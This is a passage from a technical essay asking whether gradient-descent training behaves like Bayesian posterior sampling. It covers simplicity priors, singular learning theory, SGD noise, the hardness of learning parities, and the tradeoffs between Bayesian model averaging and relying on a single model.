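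The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the prior probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the preference for simplicity is slightly weaker, and the prior falls as 2^(−0.9K), the functions with K = 120 have 1,024 times as much total probability as the functions with K = 20, even though each simple function is far more probable than each complicated one.

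This preference depended on the spread of the random starting weights. With a narrow spread, random networks produced a nearly even distribution over levels of complexity. With a spread eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this did not offset the number of complicated ones.

They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. The networks with the narrow spread made far fewer errors when the true function was simple, but both kinds did poorly when it was very complicated.

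This comparison does not fully separate the prior from the search, because a wider spread also gives gradient descent a different starting point. A further test provides stronger evidence. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. To predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be, the researchers multiplied an estimate of this likelihood at each level of complexity by that level's prior probability. The predictions captured the main trends in 1,000 training runs for different target functions and amounts of data. The test is coarser than the 2020 count of individual functions, because it groups all functions of the same complexity.

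Networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, also made more errors when the starting weights had a wider spread. The researchers cannot calculate the likelihoods for problems this large, so they argue by analogy with the seven-bit functions. Mingard and colleagues think that gradient descent probably contributes useful biases of its own, beyond those in the prior, and that these probably account for much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4.

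### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more exact account of how volume affects the posterior. It covers models in which changing the weights can leave the function unchanged, as happens in neural networks. Let n be the number of training examples, L(w) the average log loss at weights w, and φ(w) the prior density. The posterior probability of a region of weight space is proportional to

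Z = ∫ e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

where the integral runs over the region. The region's free energy is −ln Z, so a low free energy means a high posterior probability. When n is large, the free energy is about

nL + λ ln n

where L is now the lowest loss in the region. The number λ, the learning coefficient, is small when a large volume of weights comes close to that loss.

We can derive the second term in the simple case where the loss rises from its minimum as a sum of d squares, one for each of d directions in weight space. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n have little likelihood, because nL appears in the exponent. The remaining weights lie within about 1/√n of the minimum in each direction, so their volume is proportional to n^(−d/2). Minus the logarithm of this volume is (d/2) ln n plus a constant, so λ is d/2.

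In an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet gives the example of a network with ten weights. If the loss depends on the squares of all ten weights, λ is 5. If it depends on the squares of only eight, λ is 4, and the other two weights can vary freely. With a million examples, the volume factors are 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻²⁴, so the region with two free directions has a million times as much volume. λ is also smaller if the loss rises more slowly than a square in some direction. For example, a direction in which it rises as w⁴ contributes 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2.

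The formula also shows how more data can change which region has the higher posterior probability. Suppose that a region with λ = 4 has a loss 0.001 higher than a region with λ = 5. If we ignore constants, the simpler region, with λ = 4, is about 370 times as probable after 1,000 examples. The two are equally probable at about 9,100 examples, and after 20,000 the more accurate region is about 24,000 times as probable. This happens because the advantage in accuracy grows in proportion to n, while the advantage in volume grows only in proportion to ln n.

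All this describes how a Bayesian learner changes as it sees more data. Murfet says that nobody has rigorously justified applying it to the course of gradient descent, although researchers have used the analogy to come up with experiments. In transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with about three million weights, his group found four or five distinct stages of training, most of them hard to see in the loss.

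More recently, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied a single layer of attention, the part of a transformer that selects which positions in a text to use. The layer had to copy the preceding symbol at each position. Their Bayesian calculation predicts that, as the training data grows past about 300 sequences, the layer's most probable behaviour changes abruptly from spreading attention over all positions to concentrating it on the preceding one. They report that Bayesian sampling and ordinary training with Adam both confirm the transition. This extends the evidence beyond fixed Gaussian processes to a network whose internal features adapt to the data, but the network is tiny and the researchers chose the task to make the calculation possible.

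The free-energy formula may not apply to large networks. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the formula becomes exact in the limit of infinite data, but argues that a network with very many weights may need an unrealistic amount of data to approach that limit. The limiting λ also depends on which directions leave the loss exactly unchanged. If the loss changes even slightly along a direction assumed to leave it unchanged, enough data will reveal the change, and the limiting λ will be different. The post's example is a linear network that has to reproduce a matrix with a few strong patterns and a long tail of weak ones, a mix often found in the weight matrices of real networks. Treating the weak patterns as zero makes the formula's prediction wrong, even for how the free energy grows with the data. A large volume can still make a function probable in such cases,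 but a single λ need not describe that volume.

### Gradient noise as a source of posterior samples

The randomness in the experiments of 2020 came largely from the starting weights. There is another possible source of posterior samples, because stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples. If the learning rate stays constant, the weights never settle at the minimum and keep moving around it. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when this movement samples from the posterior. They assume that:

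- the errors in the estimated gradient follow a Gaussian distribution;
- the size and shape of these errors stay about the same near the minimum;
- the steps are small enough for a continuous process to approximate them;
- the loss is approximately quadratic wherever the weights move.

Under these conditions, the weights eventually follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the minimum. Its spread depends on the learning rate, so the engineer can adjust the rate to bring this distribution as close as possible to the posterior. With N training examples, batches of size B and D weights, the best constant rate is

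α = 2BD / (N × V)

where V is the variance of the gradient for a single example, added up over all the weights.

When the one-weight network from the first section trains on 750 1s and 250 0s, in batches of ten and with no penalty, the gradient for a single example has a variance of 0.1875 near the minimum. The best learning rate is therefore about 0.107. At that rate, the weight varies around its best value with a standard deviation of 0.073, the same as in the posterior. A learning rate four times as large would double this spread and exaggerate the uncertainty.

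With one weight, the right learning rate makes the match to the posterior exact. With many weights, a single rate usually gives too much spread in some directions and too little in others. Mandt and colleagues prove that the samples match the posterior exactly if a matrix rescales each step by the inverse of the gradient noise. But for a network with a million weights, this matrix would have a trillion entries. Engineers also commonly reduce the learning rate during training, which shrinks the spread around the minimum.

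Even exact samples of this kind cover only the region around one minimum. The time noise takes to carry the weights over a barrier to another minimum typically grows exponentially with the barrier's height. If "1 if square" and "1 if red" lie in separate basins, a long run could sample many versions of one rule and never find the other. The theory also describes training that continues until the weights settle into a stable distribution, while Mingard and colleagues usually stopped each run as soon as it fitted the data. Their results therefore need a different explanation, and the one they suggest is based on basins.

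In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) make the weaker claim that gradient noise steers training towards broad minima, which have more posterior volume than narrow ones of the same depth. They measure the noise by αN/B, where α is the learning rate, N is the size of the training set and B is the batch size, and predict that the best batch size is proportional to the learning rate. In a small network trained on MNIST, the prediction held for learning rates across two orders of magnitude. It also fits the result above, in which quadrupling both the batch size and the learning rate left the error about the same.

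A preference for broad minima is still not posterior sampling. Smith and Le point out that the noise from small batches varies with direction and with the weights. A standard Bayesian sampler adds noise of equal strength in every direction. Mandt and colleagues show that such a sampler approaches the posterior near a minimum as its learning rate shrinks towards zero, but overestimates the posterior's spread at any fixed rate.

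### The maximum, a draw and the average

Even if training returned an exact posterior draw, the fitted network would predict with only one function. We can compare such a draw with the MAP estimate and the average in the coloured-shapes example, where the posteriors were 0.40 for "1 if square", 0.35 for "1 if red" and 0.25 for "1 only if red and square". A draw uses "1 if square" 40% of the time, so it labels a blue square 1 with probability 0.40, which is also the posterior probability of that label. If that posterior probability is correct, the draw is wrong with probability 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.48.

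| Method | Chance of a wrong label, blue square | Chance of a wrong label, red circle |
|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Posterior draw | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Weighted vote | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The draw does better than the MAP estimate on the blue square and worse on the red circle. The weighted vote has the lowest chance of error on the blue square and ties with the MAP estimate for the lowest on the red circle.

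Drawing a model from the posterior avoids the worst failure in the row of ones. All the hypotheses there had equal weights, so static MDL with random tie-breaking was the same as a new posterior draw at each step, and it made about 6.5 mistakes instead of 1,023. The low count follows from a general bound. Suppose every hypothesis is deterministic, and let q be the share of the posterior on hypotheses that predict the next symbol wrongly. A draw is wrong with probability q, and the next symbol then rules out those hypotheses, which multiplies the remaining weight by 1 − q. Since the remaining weight can't fall below w_μ, the values of −ln(1 − q) add up to at most ln(1/w_μ). Each q is no larger than −ln(1 − q), so the expected number of mistakes is also at most ln(1/w_μ), which is 6.93 for the row of ones.

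The exponential gap for deterministic hypotheses therefore comes from always taking the maximum, and fresh draws avoid it. But a single draw that engineers keep permanently has no such guarantee. Draws can also fail when the data are partly random. In the example with a fair coin and a coin that always lands on 0, a draw can pick "always 0" after a first toss of 0, as static MDL does, so its expected log loss is also infinite.

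The cost of using a draw instead of the average has an exact formula for squared error. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn hypothesis gives to the label 1, and let m be the posterior average of p. The true label y is 0 or 1. We can write the draw's error as

p − y = (p − m) + (m − y)

When we square this and average over draws, the cross term 2(p − m)(m − y) vanishes, because p − m is zero on average. That leaves

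E(p − y)² = (m − y)² + Var(p)

The expected squared error of a single draw equals the squared error of the average plus the variance of the predictions. In the row of ones, the squared error summed over both symbols is 13.0 for fresh draws and 1.29 for the mixture, and the difference of 11.7 is the variance. If all the hypotheses make the same prediction for an input, the variance is zero and averaging doesn't change the error.

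Log loss has a corresponding inequality. Let p now be the probability that a drawn hypothesis gives to the true label. Because the curve of −ln p bends upwards, Jensen's inequality gives

−ln E(p) ≤ E(−ln p)

The left side is the log loss of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the expected log loss of a single draw. Suppose two equally probable networks give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their log losses are 0.11 and 2.30 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), which average 1.20. Their averaged prediction is 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.69. The mean squared error is 0.41 for the separate networks and 0.25 for the averaged prediction, and the difference of 0.16 is the variance of the two predictions.

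Neither result assumes that the posterior is correct or that the truth is among the hypotheses. Both hold for any set of weights, provided that the draw and the average use the same ones, so they don show that posterior weights are the best. They also compare the average only with a typical draw, and a particular draw can still do better than the average. In the example, someone who knew which network was good could use it alone and get a log loss of 0.11.

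That guarantee does not extend to the number of wrong labels. If the true rule is "1 if red", the weighted vote always mislabels a red circle, while a draw from the posterior labels it correctly 35% of the time.

If training does produce posterior draws, each network in a separately trained ensemble is an independent draw, and the networks' equally weighted average estimates the full Bayesian average. The networks don't need to be weighted by their posterior probabilities, because more probable functions already turn up more often. With k networks, the variance term in the squared error shrinks to Var(p)/k, so five networks would remove 80% of it. The gain in real ensembles has to be measured. If training favours some functions beyond their posterior probability, as it did with the randomised labels, adding networks brings the ensemble closer to the average over the functions that training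 finds, which may differ from the Bayesian average.

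## The view that training is local search and chooses differently

Gradient descent may be unable to find a function even if that function has a large share of the posterior. Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob made this objection to Bushnaq after he circulated slides presenting deep learning as a low-compute approximation of Solomonoff induction. They argued that gradient descent finds only what it can reach through a series of small improvements. Hänni's example is the wheel. People can think it up, but evolution, which also works by small changes, struggles to produce it. In a longer comment, *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*, Hänni argues that conditioning the starting distribution on the data is typically a completely different learning algorithm from gradient descent.

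### A hidden subset of 50 bits

The main example for this view is parity. Each input is a string of 50 random bits, and the label depends on a secret subset of the 50 positions. The label is 1 if the positions in the subset contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. There are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, or about 10¹⁵, and we can give them all the same prior.

Any wrong subset differs from the right one in at least one position, so the two give different labels on a random input half the time. Each noise-free example therefore rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets. The expected number of wrong subsets left is about one after 50 examples and about 0.001 after 60. On average, it takes 51.6 examples to identify the right subset. The weighted vote makes at most log₂(2⁵⁰) = 50 mistakes, by the bound given earlier for deterministic hypotheses.

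Each example is a linear equation, so the subset can be found without checking all 10¹⁵ possibilities. With three bits, let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for the positions in the subset and 0 for the others. If the input 110 has the label 1, then s₁ + s₂ is odd. If 011 has the label 1, s₂ + s₃ is odd, and if 111 has the label 0, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even. The first and third equations give s₃ = 1, the second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. Vaintrob notes in *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* that the time needed to solve the equations grows as the cube of the number of bits. For 50 bits, that is on the order of 125,000 elementary operations.

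In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with a single hidden layer of ten units per input bit, which is enough to compute any parity. The networks still did worse as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits they did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

### Why averaging destroys the signal

We can see the cause in the gradient itself. Write the labels as +1 and −1, let p(x) be the network's output and let g(x) be the rate at which that output changes when one particular weight changes. For half the squared error, the slope for that weight is the average over inputs of

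(p(x) − y) g(x)

Only the part of the slope that contains the label y depends on the hidden subset, so all of the slope's information about the subset is in the average of y × g(x).

Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The 2⁵⁰ parities therefore act as perpendicular axes, and their squared correlations with g add up to the average of g². For a subset chosen at random, the expected squared correlation is that total divided by 2⁵⁰, so the typical correlation is about 2⁻²⁵, or 3 × 10⁻⁸, of the size of g. Estimating the average from a batch of B random examples adds an error of about 1/√B of the size of g, so detecting the correlation takes batches of about 10¹⁵ examples.

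Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this bound for any differentiable network, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't help. The early steps barely depend on the subset, so the weights they lead to barely depend on it either, and the same argument applies at the next step.

The result has an older form in Kearns's statistical query model, where a learner never sees individual examples and can only ask for approximate averages over the data. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2000), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, cite parity as a problem that no such learner can solve efficiently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the theorem that the learner needs either exponentially many queries or exponentially precise answers. Solving the equations works because it uses the exact information in each example, which averaging discards.

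Training can be difficult even without barriers in the loss surface. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a model made of small tables of numbers arranged in a tree. For the parity of all n bits, the model has no spurious local minima of the relevant kind, and a downhill path leads from a state in which it has learned half of the task. But the loss falls along this path as the distance raised to the power n/2 or higher, so the path starts out extremely flat. For 50 bits, the lowest possible power is 25, and a step of 0.1 would then lower the loss by about 10⁻²⁵.

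### What the proofs cover

Vaintrob's claim that this is impossible for any batch size and starting weights is too strong. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that gradient descent with large batches and a little noise can't learn random parities efficiently, whatever the starting weights. They also prove that stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time can learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn, including parities, if the network and its starting weights are designed for the purpose. Such a network emulates the other algorithm, and the gradient steps feed it the data. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training fails with ordinary random starting weights and small batches, which fits the experiments.

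The alternative is fast only when the labels are clean. If a small fraction of the labels are flipped at random, a Bayesian can still identify the subset from a moderate number of examples, but the equations no longer have an exact solution. Blum and colleagues' algorithm for noisy parities takes slightly less than exponential time. With noise, then, every known method may be too slow to compute the posterior.

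The figure of about 50 examples also assumes a Bayesian who knows the label is a parity. One who averages over all the weights of a network has to rule out every other function the network can compute, which takes many more examples. Hänni doubts that this kind of Bayesian would generalise well. By what he calls a loose calculation, an infinitely wide network of the kind Mingard and colleagues used for comparison gives the same weight to all parities of the same size. There are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ parities of 25 bits out of 50, so such a prior would do little to single out the right one. He says he has no good evidence either way about finite networks. The parity example therefore shows that training can miss what an ideal reasoner would find, but it is unclear how much better Bayesian averaging over real networks would do.

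### Small subsets, and what a network learns first

Training does succeed when the subset is small. With 3 relevant bits out of 50 there are only 19,600 subsets, so the same bound allows a typical correlation of 0.7%, which a few tens of thousands of examples can reveal. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of up to 30. All of them could learn the task, and the number of steps grew roughly as a power of the input length, with an exponent proportional to the size of the subset.

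The error usually stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues argue that training makes gradual progress before the drop rather than finding the answer by chance. Their analysis shows that the gradient steadily strengthens the weights on the relevant bits well before the error changes. A random search is also most likely to succeed on its first try, yet in a million runs none finished much sooner than the typical one. In addition, a random network has only an exponentially small chance of resembling a sparse parity. Training therefore reaches the function that the data support by following a signal in the gradient, which weakens as the subset grows.

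Partial success does not lower the loss in this problem, because a network that computed the parity of all the right positions except one would still be wrong half the time. Vaintrob concludes that a learnable function must be a combination of simpler pieces, each of which is easy enough to find and lowers the loss when added.

This makes learning path dependent, because the pieces a network has already learned determine which others it can reach. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports researchers' conjecture that ordinary networks need about d^(k−1) steps to learn a parity of k bits out of d. Revealing one of the relevant bits turns a three-bit parity into a two-bit one. With 50 input bits, and ignoring constants, that would cut the estimate from 2,500 steps to 50. An intermediate result the network had learned for another purpose could help in the same way.

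The starting weights can matter just as much. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) studied the parity of all d bits, so there was no hidden subset to find. They proved that a network with one hidden layer learns this function in a polynomial number of steps if its hidden weights start at +1 or −1 at random. With Gaussian starting weights and everything else unchanged, it needs exponential time.

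This is because a hidden unit first computes a weighted sum of the inputs. When the inputs and weights are all +1 or −1, the sum determines how many inputs differ in sign from their weights. Whether that number is odd or even determines the label, up to a sign that is fixed for each unit. A sum with Gaussian weights has no such simple relation to the label.

Changing the starting distribution also changes the prior, but that doesn't explain the gap. A Bayesian with the Gaussian prior would still find the parity given enough examples, because some region of weight space computes it, while gradient descent from Gaussian weights stays at chance after any polynomial number of steps.

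### Where gradient noise leaves the weights

While parity concerns functions that training fails to reach, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compare the distributions directly in a case where training does reach a good fit. Their simplest model predicts y as u × w × x, where u and w are weights. If the best value of u × w is 1, then the pairs (u, w) = (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all compute the best function. We can multiply u by any positive number and divide w by the same number without changing any prediction. They call this a rescaling symmetry, and it also occurs in networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs).

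Exact gradient descent with very small steps keeps u² − w² constant. Noise from random batches shrinks u² − w² towards zero, so the weights drift along the curve of equally good settings until u and w have the same size. The long-run distribution therefore lies entirely on the lines where |u| = |w|. Those lines have no area, so a posterior that spreads smoothly over the plane gives them zero probability.

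The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite whenever the first distribution puts probability where the second puts none. Here it is infinite whichever distribution comes first, and Ziyin and colleagues conclude that stochastic gradient descent is likely to fail to approximate a posterior. Mandt and colleagues had assumed that the noise stays about the same near the minimum, but in this model it disappears in some directions.

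The result depends on several assumptions:

- the steps are small enough for a continuous random process to stand in for them;
- training continues at a constant learning rate until the distribution settles;
- the rescaling symmetry is exact;
- for the full distribution, the network is a diagonal linear one, which adds up products of weights and has no non-linear units.

Ziyin and colleagues call this a minimal model. Even a little spread around the balanced settings can make the divergence finite rather than infinite, and when they trained a two-layer ReLU network, the sizes of the layers balanced only approximately.

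More importantly, the divergence compares distributions over weights. Since the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) make the same predictions, two such distributions can be infinitely far apart and still agree on every input. So an infinite divergence doesn't by itself contradict Mingard and colleagues, who counted functions.

Another part of the analysis does concern predictions. Let T be the learning rate divided by the batch size. In the two-layer model, if T exceeds a critical value, the product of the weights collapses to zero and the network learns nothing. When y is x plus noise, where x and the noise each have variance 1, the critical value is 1/3. The posterior would still concentrate near a product of 1 as data accumulated. Below the critical value, the most likely product approaches the best fit only as T goes to zero, so Ziyin and colleagues accept that the method can be a good Bayesian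 sampler at small learning rates.

### The replies

Bushnaq accepted the point about what training can find and called his slides a zeroth-order story, but he disputed how much follows from the search being local. A search that moves locally from one second to the next may not look local over a long period, because what it has learned can change which data it tries to fit next and what kind of function it tries. For example, someone designing a car might first imagine a setting where wheels turn without engines, and then bring the design back to the real problem. Rules for deciding what to think about could develop in the same way, and might eventually include formal logic.

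Vaintrob expects that an advanced language model could solve a parity problem by reasoning from the mathematics it has read, even though training on parity examples alone would fail. He claims that networks reach such abilities through intermediate skills, and that their solutions are general but less efficient than the ones a Bayesian would prefer. He also thinks it is often reasonable to treat gradient descent and Bayesian learning as the same within one basin or for simple circuits.

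Skalse notes that training matches posterior sampling only for some starting distributions. If every weight starts at zero, he says, training will certainly not behave like sampling from a posterior with that starting point as its prior. Such a prior puts all its probability on one setting of the weights, so no data could change it.

Given these concessions, few people still defend an exact match. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) treats "training samples from the Bayesian posterior" as a useful starting point that is probably false for real networks. The remaining dispute is about how large the differences are and on which tasks they occur.

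### Tests that could separate the views

The posterior view treats the starting weights as the source of the randomness, so it is consistent with different starting weights giving different results. Changing the order of the examples is a better test. If the examples are independent, the posterior depends only on which ones the learner has seen. Suppose that many networks train on the same data until they fit it, half with the easy examples first and half in random order. If the two groups differ in how often they learn each function, at least one group is not sampling from the posterior.

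Researchers could also choose tasks where the posterior strongly favours a function that has no useful partial versions. Parities are suitable because including more bits weakens the gradient signal while the rule stays easy to state. The two views predict the same outcome when two bits are relevant, but their predictions should differ more as that number grows.

Both tests need a trustworthy estimate of the posterior, but the usual samplers for large networks move in small steps, like gradient descent. Hänni suspects that in any realistic time such a sampler would move from its starting point to a nearby good fit and stay there. If it agreed with gradient descent, that might only show that two local searches behave alike.

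*Almost Bayesian* (2025) trained many identical networks on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, grouped the solutions into clusters, and used a sampler of this type to estimate the local posterior. Ordinary training favoured one cluster more than the sampler did. The two distributions almost agreed after tempering, which usually means raising each probability to a power and rescaling. With a power of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.67 and 0.33.

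How researchers select their runs also affects the comparison. Lavie and colleagues, whose attention experiment matched the Bayesian prediction, excluded training runs that had got stuck at poor minima. They explain that the match depends on this exclusion because their posterior can't get stuck in that way. Excluding these runs is reasonable when testing a theory of the posterior, but it removes the cases in which the search matters most.

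The image experiments of Mingard and colleagues have a similar limitation. Handwritten digits contain many partial cues, and learning each one lowers the loss a little, so gradient descent can probably take small steps to most of the functions that the posterior favours. Agreement between gradient descent and the posterior on such a task is weak evidence that they would agree on tasks where no partial cues lead to the best function.

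These experiments also provide little evidence about rare behaviours. Suppose a network behaves differently on one input in 10,000. A list of 100 test images has only about a 1% chance of containing such an input, so the experiment would nearly always count this network and a normal one as the same function. Even when the experiment can distinguish the functions, agreement within a factor of ten would allow a behaviour with a posterior probability of 1% to appear in 10% of trained networks. To measure such a difference, researchers would have to choose test inputs that trigger the behaviour and count how often each method produces it.

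## The case for relying on one model

Scientists usually choose one theory that fits their data, test it, and replace it when it fails. They rarely average over every theory that fits. The main guarantee for the Bayesian average, Solomonoff's bound, assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, which is seldom the case for networks of a fixed design or models of an election. Critics of averaging argue that when no hypothesis is true, a single well-tested model can do as well or better, and in some cases the Bayesian average predicts worse than one of the hypotheses in it.

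### The best explanation and the bad lot

A doctor who sees a fever, a rash and white spots in the mouth concludes that the patient has measles, because nothing else would explain all the symptoms as well. This is inference to the best explanation, also called abduction (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Abduction*, 2011). Gilbert Harman, quoted in *Inferring and Explaining*, describes it as concluding that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other would. Peter Lipton later distinguished the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if true, and argued that loveliness is a guide to truth.

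Harman adds that people must be able to reject the rival explanations before they draw the conclusion. The training set of red squares and blue circles gives no grounds for rejecting either "1 if square" or "1 if red", so it doesn't meet his condition. Someone who follows Lipton might still find one rule lovelier, but a Bayesian can give that rule a higher prior and keep the other. Harman's inference therefore supports a single model mainly when the evidence has ruled out the others, and averaging would then change little.

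Bas van Fraassen objected that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), he and his colleagues point out that people can choose only among the explanations they have thought of. Even if the best of all possible explanations were always true, people would need a further premise to conclude that the best one they have thought of is true.

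This objection also applies to averaging. Suppose the true rule for the coloured shapes is "1 if it has corners", which is not on the list. This rule fits the training data and labels a blue triangle 1. All three rules on the list label the triangle 0, so their average assigns probability 1 to the wrong label.

Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, divides replies to van Fraassen into revisionary ones, which reformulate the inference, and reactionary ones, which reject the objection itself. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, takes the revisionary line and would allow the inference only to people who have justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations, which usually means fairly late in an inquiry. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, argues that comparing an explanation with its rivals plays no part in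 justifying belief in it. If he is right, we should be able to judge a model without a list of alternatives.

### Checking a model against the data

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, start from the view that every model used in social science is false and that enough data would reject any of them. They use Bayes' rule to estimate the parameters within a model, but doubt that it can tell anyone which model is true. They argue that adding "none of the above" to the list of models doesn't solve the problem, because even if someone could say how probable the data are under that option, including it could substantially change the other models' posterior probabilities.

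They recommend posterior predictive checks instead. The statistician fits the model, then many times over draws parameter values from the posterior and uses them to simulate a dataset the same size as the real one. If the real data have a feature that the simulated datasets almost never have, the model is wrong in that respect.

Suppose that 100 coin tosses give fifty 1s followed by fifty 0s. A model of independent tosses with an unknown bias puts the bias close to 0.5, and nothing in that posterior looks wrong. But datasets simulated from it switch between 1 and 0 about 49 times on average, while the real data switch once. This comparison is enough to reject the model, even if nobody has an alternative yet.

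Gelman and Shalizi describe how Gelman's team modeled American voters without ever calculating the probability that any of their models was true. The team first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs comparing the data with the fitted model showed that this was wrong, so they let the effect vary by state and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, even this larger model failed to fit, so they expanded it again.

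There is also a technical reason to distrust such probabilities, the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. A detail of the prior that barely affects the estimates within a model can greatly affect the comparison between models. In one example, 100 measurements average 0.3, and each has Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Model A fixes the true mean at zero, while model B gives it a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The two models start out equally probable.

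| Standard deviation of B's prior | B's estimate of the mean | Posterior odds | Averaged estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.297 | 8.6 to 1 for B | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.300 | 11 to 1 for A | 0.02 |

Someone who uses only model B can largely ignore the width of the prior, which averaging the two models would require them to choose carefully, perhaps with little basis for the choice.

Gelman and Shalizi would rather build a larger model that includes both A and B as special cases than choose between them. For example, one theory holds that voters choose the party closest to their own position, and another that they prefer a party that goes further in their direction. Gelman would fit a model in which voters do both. Fitting the larger model gives a posterior over its parameters, so many hypotheses remain. Gelman and Shalizi also accept that posterior probabilities of models can help with prediction,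 as long as nobody takes them too seriously.

Model checking can reject a model but gives no way to choose between models that fit equally well. All three rules for the coloured shapes reproduce the training labels exactly, so they pass every check on those data. Gelman and Shalizi's argument is therefore mostly against a closed list of hypotheses, and it gives little reason to keep only one of those that pass the checks.

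### When every hypothesis is false

Bayes' rule still produces a posterior when no hypothesis is true. Gelman and Shalizi give the approximate result for a large number n of observations:

P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × e^(−n(d(h) − d*))

Here d(h) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence per observation between the true source and h, and d* is the smallest such divergence in the class. If a hypothesis has a log loss 0.01 nats per observation above the minimum, its posterior weight relative to the best hypothesis shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 after 1,000 observations. Under fairly mild conditions, the posterior therefore concentrates on the hypothesis with the lowest expected log loss.

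The most probable hypothesis may not be the best one for the task. Suppose hypothesis A gives its preferred label a probability of 0.999 and is right 90% of the time, while B gives its preferred label 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. A's average log loss is 0.69, because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and B's is 0.50. After 100 typical examples, B is about 200 million times as probable as A if they started out equally probable, but an engineer who wanted the most correct labels would choose A.

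A Bayesian can fix this case by widening the class of hypotheses. If A's confidence is adjustable, the posterior will concentrate on a version of A with a confidence of about 0.9, which has a log loss of 0.33. Training a single network on log loss has the same problem, and the same change fixes it. The example therefore supports choosing hypotheses by the right measure, whether one keeps a single hypothesis or many.

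Pedro Domingos compared several ways of combining models and was surprised that Bayesian averaging came last. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, argues that this result is not surprising. Bayesian averaging assumes that one hypothesis produced all the data, so its weights move onto a single hypothesis as more data come in.

Minka's example has three overlapping circles, and a point belongs to the class if it lies in at least two of them. Each hypothesis is one circle. An equal vote among the three is always right, but the Bayesian average shifts its weight onto the circle that fits slightly better, and gets worse as the data accumulate. Minka says this shift will eventually happen even if the error rates are 20% and 19.99%.

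Suppose a shape's true label is 1 if it has at least two of the properties red, square and large, and all eight combinations of these properties are equally common. The three hypotheses are "1 if red", "1 if square" and "1 if large". Each is wrong on two of the eight combinations, but a majority vote that counts them equally is always right.

Now suppose a Bayesian assumes that one of the three rules is true and that a random 25% of the labels are wrong. Each extra training error divides a rule's weight by three. With equal priors, a rule that has made one error fewer than each of its rivals gets 60% of the posterior, so the average predicts the same labels as that rule. A lead of ten errors makes it 59,049 times as probable as each rival. With a lot of data, one rule will almost certainly be ahead by chance, and the average will then mislabel a quarter of all shapes, just as the MAP estimate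 does.

So neither Bayesian averaging nor selection has an advantage over the other here, and the equal vote beats both. Minka's remedy is to widen the class again by averaging over linear combinations of the hypotheses. On the three circles, the result approaches the equal vote.

### A good classifier that the posterior misses

In Minka's example, the posterior at least converges on the best single hypothesis. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, by Grünwald and Langford, constructs a problem in which it never does, no matter how much data there is.

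Grünwald and Langford's problem has an infinite list of classifiers, which are rules that output 0 or 1. We can choose the numbers so that one good classifier is wrong on 20% of inputs and each of the others is wrong on 35%. Each bad classifier guesses at random on the 70% of inputs that are hard and is always right on the other 30%. To apply Bayes' rule, they make the standard assumption that each classifier errs with some fixed probability, the same for every input. No hypothesis of this form is true here, because the bad classifiers all agree on the easy inputs, and their agreement reveals the right label.

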